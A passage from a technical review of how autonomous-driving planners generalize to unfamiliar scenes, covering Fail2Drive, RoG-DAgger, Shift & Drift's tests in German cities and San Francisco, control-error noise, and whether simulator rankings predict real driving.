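|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| BLUE | 84.0 | 59.0 | 25.0 | 29.8 |
| AlignDrive | 75.7 | 62.7 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
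| BevAD | 83.3 | 68.7 | 14.6 | 17.6 |
| TFv6 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 22.6 | 24.3 |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 21.1 |

SimLingo normally generates a short text about the scene before it plans. On Bench2Drive, this text improved driving on 14.5% of routes and worsened it on 23.6%. BLUE leaves SimLingo unchanged but adds a small network that uses SimLingo's internal values to determine, at each moment, whether to generate the text or plan directly.

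BLUE's success rate was 4.7 points higher than SimLingo's on ordinary routes and 4.0 points higher on altered ones. Its drop from ordinary to altered routes was therefore slightly larger in points, though slightly smaller as a share of its success on ordinary routes. These results give no sign that BLUE is specifically better at handling novelty.

BevAD was more robust than BLUE. Their success rates on ordinary drives were about the same, but BevAD's was nearly 10 points higher on the altered drives. Because their ordinary scores are similar, BevAD's drop is smaller whether it is measured in points or as a percentage. BevAD's wider view may be part of the reason, since it uses six cameras and BLUE uses one.

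BridgeDrive has the highest success rate on altered routes, at 75%, but it fails on them five times as often as on ordinary routes. It also never stopped in the 12 drives at the blocked widths that Bulat and colleagues tested. A model can have a good average over 17 kinds of change and still have a serious weakness in one of them.

#### More practice in dangerous situations

A planner may also fail in a new scene because it has had too little practice avoiding collisions of any kind. To test a remedy, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, let SimLingo drive CARLA's public training routes and had an expert take over when braking alone could no longer prevent a collision. They then trained SimLingo on the expert's corrections.

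Zhong and colleagues first had to improve the expert, PDM-Lite, because in about 30% of the recorded moments before a takeover, its own plan would still have led to a collision. PDM-Lite mostly responds to a predicted collision by braking along its existing path, which fails if there is too little room to stop. They added paths shifted by increasing amounts away from the direction in which the other road user was moving, simulated each briefly, and kept only those that avoided a collision and stayed within permitted lanes.

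After this training, SimLingo's success rate on Fail2Drive's altered routes rose from 55% to 66%. Its harmonic mean for new behaviours nearly doubled, from 31.2 to 62.0, although the extra training did not use Fail2Drive's scenes. Part of the original fall was therefore due to too little practice in dangerous situations. However, the score with irrelevant objects dropped from 86.8 to 80.7, which may be because SimLingo had learned to react more readily to danger and so also reacted more often when there was none.

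Success on Bench2Drive also rose by 6.2 points, so the gain was not limited to novel scenes. The two benchmarks use different routes, so subtracting one gain from the other would not give the improvement in generalization. Measuring that improvement requires scores on both routes in each Fail2Drive pair.

#### Developing on the test routes

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the smallest generalization gap of any recent system, but its developers used the benchmark to improve it. It combines an existing planner with hand-designed skills for tasks such as passing an obstacle or timing a merge. For example, the planner might steer while a skill controls the speed. Coding agents examine records of earlier drives and revise the skills without retraining the planner.

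With this system, BridgeDrive succeeded in 99.0% of ordinary drives and 94.0% of altered ones, a relative fall of 5%. But Huang and colleagues developed the final stage of the system on Fail2Drive. Although the network weights stayed fixed, the code that uses them changed in response to the test scenes. The 94.0% therefore doesn't measure how the system would cope with scenes its developers had not seen.

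The result still helps explain the other planners' gaps. Once developers had taken the new scenes into account, a system built around BridgeDrive did nearly as well on the altered routes as on the ordinary ones, so most of the altered routes can't be inherently very difficult. Unfamiliarity probably caused much of BridgeDrive's original 20-point fall.

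## Shift outside CARLA: new cities and control errors

CARNOVEL and Fail2Drive both run in CARLA, where other cars follow hard-coded rules and pedestrians walk along simple paths, so some of their results could reflect quirks of the simulator. For example, a planner might fail at a roundabout only because CARLA's cars enter it in a way that human drivers would not. Tests on recordings of real traffic can help check for this, because the recordings have different faults from CARLA's.

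### Forecasting vehicles in real cities

Filos and colleagues also tested RIP on data from a forecasting challenge based on nuScenes. RIP had to predict a path, and its score was the average distance between the predicted positions sₜ and the recorded ones sₜ*:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ − sₜ*‖

On 2,073 scenes from Boston, the error was 3.64 metres for DIM, 3.53 for RIP-BCM, 3.39 for RIP-MA and 3.29 for RIP-WCM. The recordings don't include goal positions, so these forecasts used only the imitation term. RIP-MA and RIP-WCM also beat three older methods, although the paper lists identical scores for those methods in Boston and Singapore. Those scores are probably averages over the whole test set, copied from earlier papers.

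The challenge's organisers had already split the scenes into training and test sets, so Filos and colleagues caution that they "cannot guarantee that the evaluation is under distribution shifts". RIP-WCM's 10% improvement over DIM in Boston could come entirely from ordinary scenes.

A year later, Malinin and colleagues released the Shifts dataset and used it to test RIP under a known shift. The dataset's vehicle-motion part contains 600,000 ten-second scenes from six locations. A model receives the first five seconds of a scene and predicts the next five. The final test compares dry-weather scenes from Moscow, like those in training, with scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some of them in rain or snow.

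The table shows the error of the best of up to five predicted paths. RIP-BC uses simple behaviour-cloning networks, and RIP-DIM uses deep imitative models.

| Version | Models | Moscow (m) | New cities (m) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIP-BC | 1 | 0.829 | 1.084 | 31% |
| RIP-BC | 5 | 0.777 | 1.014 | 31% |
| RIP-DIM | 1 | 0.759 | 0.942 | 24% |
| RIP-DIM | 5 | 0.728 | 0.918 | 26% |

An ensemble of five models forecast better than a single model in both conditions, but its error grew by about the same percentage as the single model's in the new cities. The ensemble seems to have improved forecasting in general, with no sign of extra robustness to the shift.

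RIP's uncertainty score barely distinguished new cities from familiar ones, but it was much better at identifying poor forecasts. Malinin and colleagues replaced forecasts with the true paths, starting with the most uncertain, and plotted the remaining average error against the share of forecasts kept. With a useless score, the area under this curve would be about half the average error, or 0.54 metres for five RIP-BC models (using an error weighted by the model's confidence in each path). The actual area was 0.26 metres. A car could use such a score to decide when to ask for help, even if it couldn't detect that it was in a new city.

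However, both tests are open-loop. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* found no correlation between displacement error and driving score across seven methods in CARLA. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found almost no correlation in nuPlan, a simulator built on real recordings. RIP's forecasts are therefore weak evidence about how it would drive in a real city.

### Driving among recorded traffic

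*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses real traffic recordings from four German cities and San Francisco for closed-loop tests of planners developed for nuPlan, whose own recordings come from North America and Singapore. The planners received no further training. In nuPlan, a planner takes the place of one recorded driver and receives a map and the positions of other road users, so it doesn't have to interpret camera images.

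The new scenes come from drone recordings. A car's sensors miss vehicles hidden behind other vehicles, so a planner that leaves the recorded path in an ordinary nuPlan scene may drive through space that was actually occupied. A drone records nearly everything from above, which removes this problem.

Drone footage has no car with sensors for the planner to replace, so Canevaro and colleagues had to choose one:

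1. They converted the road maps to nuPlan's format and cut the recordings into overlapping 18-second windows.
2. In each window, every car that exceeded 1 m/s and didn't overlap another road user became the planner's car in a separate scenario.
3. They replayed each car's recorded path in the simulator and discarded scenarios in which it caused a collision, left the road or made too little progress.
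4. A person inspected the remaining scenarios and corrected the routes where necessary.

This left 1,182 scenarios, each with three seconds of history and 15 seconds of driving. They contain many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's usual test scenes.

Canevaro and colleagues tested five planners. PDM-Closed, which won the nuPlan challenge, follows hand-written rules. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner imitate human drivers, and Diffusion Planner generates its plans from random noise. PLUTO adds a rule-based refinement step to an imitation planner. CaRL learned through reinforcement learning, by driving in the simulator and receiving rewards for progress, safety and comfort.

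nuPlan's score runs from 0 to 100. A serious safety violation sets the score for a scenario to zero, and otherwise the score is a weighted average of several measures. In non-reactive tests, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. In reactive tests, the other vehicles follow the intelligent driver model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead.

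| Driver | nuPlan, non-reactive | New cities, non-reactive | Relative fall | nuPlan, reactive | New cities, reactive | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 48.07 | 48% | 92.12 | 49.95 | 46% |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 34.00 | 60% | 76.95 | 49.44 | 36% |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 36.74 | 60% | 92.06 | 63.03 | 32% |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 37.49 | 58% | 82.80 | 49.39 | 40% |
| CaRL | 93.87 | 72.57 | 23% | 93.12 | 70.27 | 25% |
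| Recorded human | 96.39 | 90.71 | 6% | 82.02 | 71.63 | 13% |

Four of the five planners scored within 4 points of each other on ordinary non-reactive scenes, but their scores in the new cities ranged from 36.74 to 72.57. Imitation planners therefore also do much worse in unfamiliar scenes outside CARLA. PDM-Closed, which doesn't learn by imitation, lost almost half its score too, so imitation can't be the only cause.

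The ranking depends on how the other vehicles behave. PLUTO scored 11 points below PDM-Closed with recorded traffic but 13 points above it with reactive traffic. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that the reactive IDM vehicles leave PLUTO a larger safety margin than the recorded drivers did.

#### The weight of one city

Sindelfingen, a town near Stuttgart, supplies 490 of the 1,182 scenarios, or 41%. It also accounts for much of CaRL's advantage.

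| Non-reactive score | Scenarios | PDM-Closed | PLUTO | Diffusion Planner | CaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sindelfingen | 490 | 27.22 | 11.94 | 49.16 | 73.51 |
| Stuttgart | 206 | 59.59 | 55.44 | 31.57 | 72.73 |
| Munich | 205 | 57.02 | 45.57 | 21.50 | 57.59 |
| San Francisco | 180 | 77.77 | 59.53 | 36.80 | 86.47 |
| Berlin | 101 | 54.58 | 61.98 | 26.57 | 73.33 |

CaRL leads PDM-Closed by 24.5 points overall, but by only 9.1 without Sindelfingen, and the two are tied in Munich. Diffusion Planner did better in Sindelfingen than in any other city, while PLUTO and PDM-Closed had their worst results there, so the five cities must pose different problems.

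The number of scenarios also overstates the independent evidence. Each window can yield several scenarios with the same street and traffic, and neighbouring windows overlap by six seconds. CARNOVEL's ten attempts at each roundabout have a similar problem, though it is probably milder here because each scenario has a different car and route.

### Does CaRL degrade gracefully?

Canevaro and colleagues write that CaRL "degrades gracefully", keeping up both safety and progress. Its average score supports the claim of graceful degradation, falling by about a quarter while PDM-Closed's fell by nearly half. The separate results for collisions and progress are less favorable. In this table, "no collision" is the percentage of new-city scenarios without a collision that was the planner's fault, and "progress" compares the distance the planner covered with the human driver's.

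| Planner | No collision, non-reactive | Progress, non-reactive | No collision, reactive | Progress, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 89.25 | 50.21 | 90.10 | 53.03 |
| PlanTF | 86.04 | 36.22 | 83.76 | 58.71 |
| PLUTO | 88.98 | 39.14 | 89.33 | 60.57 |
| Diffusion Planner | 78.93 | 48.65 | 71.99 | 74.33 |
| CaRL | 89.25 | 83.29 | 84.43 | 84.12 |

With recorded traffic, CaRL and PDM-Closed had the same collision result, so CaRL's higher score came mainly from driving further. With reactive traffic, CaRL caused a collision in 15.6% of scenarios and PDM-Closed in 9.9%, but CaRL also drove further, which gave it more opportunities to collide. Dividing the collision percentage by progress gives almost the same ratio for both, 0.185 and 0.187.

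CaRL therefore didn't drive less safely for the distance it covered, but its failures were no less serious. PDM-Closed often failed by barely moving, which is safer on most streets than a collision. Canevaro and colleagues don't report collision rates for the ordinary nuPlan scenes, so their results don't show how much of its safety CaRL kept.

#### A reward that resembles the test

CaRL's training rewarded progress, safety and comfort, and nuPlan's score measures much the same things. An imitation planner learns to match human paths, so it loses points whenever a human-like path scores badly. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and offer it as one explanation for CaRL's robustness, since a reward for progress applies equally in Munich and Singapore.

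The overlap can't be the whole explanation, because PDM-Closed's rules are also designed around the qualities nuPlan measures, yet its score fell by 48%. CaRL learned its behaviour, unlike PDM-Closed, and trained in closed loop with both recorded and reactive traffic, unlike the imitation planners. Canevaro and colleagues leave open how much each difference contributes. Retraining CaRL with a different reward, or scoring all five planners on a measure absent from CaRL's reward, would help answer this. They also tested only one planner trained by reinforcement learning, so their results are weak evidence about the method in general.

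#### Looser limits for the new cities

Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several of nuPlan's scoring limits for the new cities:

| Limit | nuPlan default | New cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance outside the drivable area | 0.3 m | 3.0 m |
| Driving against traffic, full violation | 6 m | 10 m |
| Minimum time to collision | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Maximum forward acceleration | 2.40 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |

They had good reason not to use the default limits, under which the recorded human drivers scored only about 65, mostly because of manoeuvres that had been safe in reality. In a street shared with pedestrians, a sensible driver may pass close to people or briefly use the opposite lane.

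But the limits also affect how the planners compare. In the examples that Canevaro and colleagues show, CaRL enters the opposite lane to pass parked vehicles, where most of the other planners get stuck, and to avoid a pedestrian. Both moves may be reasonable, but a looser limit on driving against traffic favours a planner that makes them. Even with the looser limits, CaRL scored lowest of the five planners for driving in the correct direction in non-reactive tests, at 97.03. The paper gives a score under the default limits only for the human drivers, so readers can't tell how much the change helped CaRL.

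The relative falls are also slightly misleading, because the ordinary nuPlan scores apparently use the stricter limits. If Canevaro and colleagues had used those limits everywhere, every planner's fall would have been at least as large as reported.

### Errors in acceleration and steering

Errors can compound even on familiar streets. nuPlan normally moves the car with a simplified model of vehicle dynamics, but a real car may respond late or pull to one side. Canevaro and colleagues tested the effect of such deviations separately by adding errors to the planner's commanded acceleration a and steering rate δ̇.

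In one version, the simulator draws a fresh error at every step:

a_applied = a_commanded + ε_a, where ε_a ~ N(0, σ_a²)

δ̇_applied = δ̇_commanded + ε_δ, where ε_δ ~ N(0, σ_δ²)

At the highest of three levels, σ_a is 1.5 m/s² and σ_δ is 0.3 radians per second (about 17 degrees per second). The error at each step is independent of the one before, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

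The other version produces errors that persist for a while, as a crosswind or a misaligned wheel might. It uses an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each error xₖ₊₁ depends on the previous one:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + θ(μ − xₖ)Δt + σ√Δt εₖ, where εₖ ~ N(0, 1)

The simulator adds x to the commanded acceleration and runs a second, independent process for the steering rate. Since μ is 0 and θ is 2 per second, the middle term pulls the error back towards zero. The correlation between two errors τ seconds apart is e^(−2τ), or 37% for errors half a second apart.

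Canevaro and colleagues used the same values of σ in both versions so that readers could compare them directly, but σ has a different meaning in each. The persistent errors have a typical size of σ ÷ √(2θ), or half of σ, so at any moment they are about half as large as the independent ones. They still move the car further off course because they accumulate. If the simulator takes steps of 0.1 seconds and the planner makes no corrections, then after four seconds at the highest level, independent errors typically change the car's speed by 0.95 m/s and persistent errors by about 1.4 m/s.

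The next table gives non-reactive scores without errors and at the highest level of each type, averaged over three random seeds.

| Planner | nuPlan, no errors | nuPlan, independent | nuPlan, persistent | New cities, no errors | New cities, independent | New cities, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 76.46 | 70.45 | 48.07 | 41.37 | 40.93 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 51.97 | 42.69 | 34.00 | 29.23 | 23.07 |
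| PLUTO | 92.88 | 67.87 | 63.39 | 36.74 | 30.66 | 29.77 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 63.40 | 52.90 | 37.49 | 32.97 | 30.03 |
| CaRL | 93.87 | 88.40 | 87.08 | 72.57 | 69.57 | 68.63 |

Persistent errors lowered Diffusion Planner's score on ordinary nuPlan scenes by 37 points and CaRL's by only 7. In one example, Diffusion Planner slowly drifts out of its lane and into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stays near the centre. Diffusion Planner's results had a standard deviation of 7.5 points between seeds at the highest level of both types of error. Even with that variation, it clearly did worse than CaRL, but the 10-point difference between the two types of error is uncertain.

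This is stronger evidence for CaRL than the new-city scores, because the scenes and scoring limits stay the same and only the car's response changes. But CaRL's training may resemble this test more than the other planners' training does. Reinforcement learning randomly varies the planner's actions, so CaRL had plenty of practice correcting small deviations. The imitation planners also trained on some artificially displaced starting states, but apparently this was not enough. A RIP planner trained on CARNOVEL's demonstrations, which contain no recoveries, might do badly in this test even on streets from its training data.

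In Canevaro and colleagues' results, persistent errors lowered every planner's score by fewer points in the new cities than on ordinary scenes. PDM-Closed, for example, lost 7 points in the new cities and 22 on ordinary scenes. This seems to contradict their claim that errors compound the difficulty of the new cities. One likely reason for the smaller drops is that a scenario that already scores zero can't score any lower.

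### Realistic traffic and controlled changes

In a new city, the street layout, the number of pedestrians and local driving habits all change at once. In *Shift & Drift*, the recording method and the scoring limits changed too. Canevaro and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the effects of layout, crowding and driving habits.

In San Francisco, Diffusion Planner scored 36.80, 59% below its ordinary nuPlan score, even though its training data include North American streets. German driving habits can't explain that drop. The converted maps probably don't explain it either, because the human drivers' recorded paths scored 93.97 in the same scenes.

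Recorded traffic is hard to alter because the people in it responded to what was around them at the time. If an experimenter adds a stalled lorry to a recording, the recorded cars will drive straight through it. Replacing the recorded drivers with a formula such as IDM lets the cars react, but the traffic then differs from what the drone recorded. Canevaro and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own paths in both kinds of traffic. The paths caused no collisions with recorded traffic, because the researchers had removed every scenario in which they did. When IDM controlled the other vehicles, the same paths led to at-fault collisions in 22% of scenarios, because those vehicles had moved to places they never occupied in reality and the replayed car couldn't respond.

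Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements even in the reactive tests, so some collisions in crowded scenes may be artefacts, like those that CARLA's careless pedestrians cause.

CARLA has the opposite strengths. An experimenter can place a lorry on an otherwise unchanged road and let every vehicle respond, which is how Fail2Drive measures its generalization gap. But a simple program controls those responses. The finding would be much more secure if planners did worse on both kinds of test for the same reason. So far the evidence from the two kinds of test is only loosely connected, because Canevaro and colleagues tested none of the planners from CARNOVEL or Fail2Drive, and the planners in nuPlan never had to recognize an object from an image.

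### Do simulator rankings predict real driving?

A developer choosing between two planners needs a simulator to rank them correctly, even if both scores are wrong. Testing whether it does requires several planners that can drive both in the simulator and on a real road, and few can. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) explains that most planners trained in simulation depend on inputs that no real vehicle has, such as a perfect view from above, and on the simulator's model of how a car responds to its controls. Tests of such planners in full-size cars without further training remain very rare.

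The closest agreement between simulation and real driving comes from NVIDIA's *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared one driving policy's real drives with simulated versions that a neural network had reconstructed from the recordings. The comparison covered 138 scenes at intersections and 75 on curved roads. Real and simulated values had a correlation above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane.

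A correlation this high makes road testing cheaper. Luo and colleagues measure the difference between road and simulator on the paired scenes, then use it to correct the simulator's average over many more scenes. With n paired scenes, k extra simulated ones and correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [1 − ρ²k/(k + n)] × Var(F)

where F is the real-world measurement. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, 138 paired scenes gave as precise an estimate as 807 road scenes would have given alone. The benefit disappears when the simulator is poor. For a four-legged robot in the same study, the correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07.

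But Luo and colleagues compared scenes rather than planners, so even a perfect correlation would not mean that the simulator ranks planners correctly. A simulator could overrate one planner by 20 points in every scene and still have a perfect correlation for that planner. If it scored a second planner accurately, it would rank the two incorrectly whenever the second planner's true lead was less than 20 points. The reconstructed scenes also came from drives by the same policy, so the simulated car probably stayed close to the recorded path. A planner that leaves this path is a much harder test of the reconstruction.

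Evidence about whether simulators rank systems correctly comes from small indoor robots. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which nine navigation models drove a robot in a laboratory and in a simulation built from a scan of it. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.18, and nine of the 36 possible pairs of models changed order between the two settings. Tuning the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844. A simulator can therefore rank systems badly before calibration and fairly well afterward, at least for one robot in one building. Neither CARNOVEL nor Fail2Drive calibrates CARLA against a real car.

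Perception may be harder to simulate accurately than the car's motion. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) built a simulated copy of a small car and its indoor tracks, then ran two driving systems in matched real and simulated scenes. They also tested mixed set-ups, such as a real car that received simulated images and a real car whose camera images had virtual obstacles added. Some failures did not carry over between set-ups, and differences in sensing affected the driving more than differences in how the car moved. The set-up with real images and virtual obstacles came closest to real driving.

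If the same holds for full-size cars, it matters most for Fail2Drive, where most planners drive from rendered camera images. The nuPlan planners receive exact positions, so the test excludes this source of error, though they would still face it on real roads. A camera planner's failure at an oddly shaped CARLA obstacle could partly reflect how the simulator draws it. This can't explain the failures of PlanT 2.0, a privileged planner that doesn't use camera images.

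*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. CARLA was the most common simulator, with 45 studies. Only 37 studies tested a complete driving system, and only eight of those covered end-to-end systems, the kind that dominates Fail2Drive. Many studies make simulated images or traffic more realistic, but that alone doesn't make test results more reliable. A more realistic image may not change how the system drives, and a small timing error can still turn a near miss into a collision.

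The review calls for benchmarks that run the same system through matched simulated and physical tests and count how often it passes in simulation but fails on the road (false confidence) and how often the reverse happens (a false alarm). Suppose planner A passes 90 of 100 scenes in simulation and 70 on a test track, while planner B passes 80 and 75. The simulation overestimates both planners, but the larger problem is that it ranks A above B when B does better on the track. The matched results could show a developer which scenes had different outcomes in simulation and on the track.
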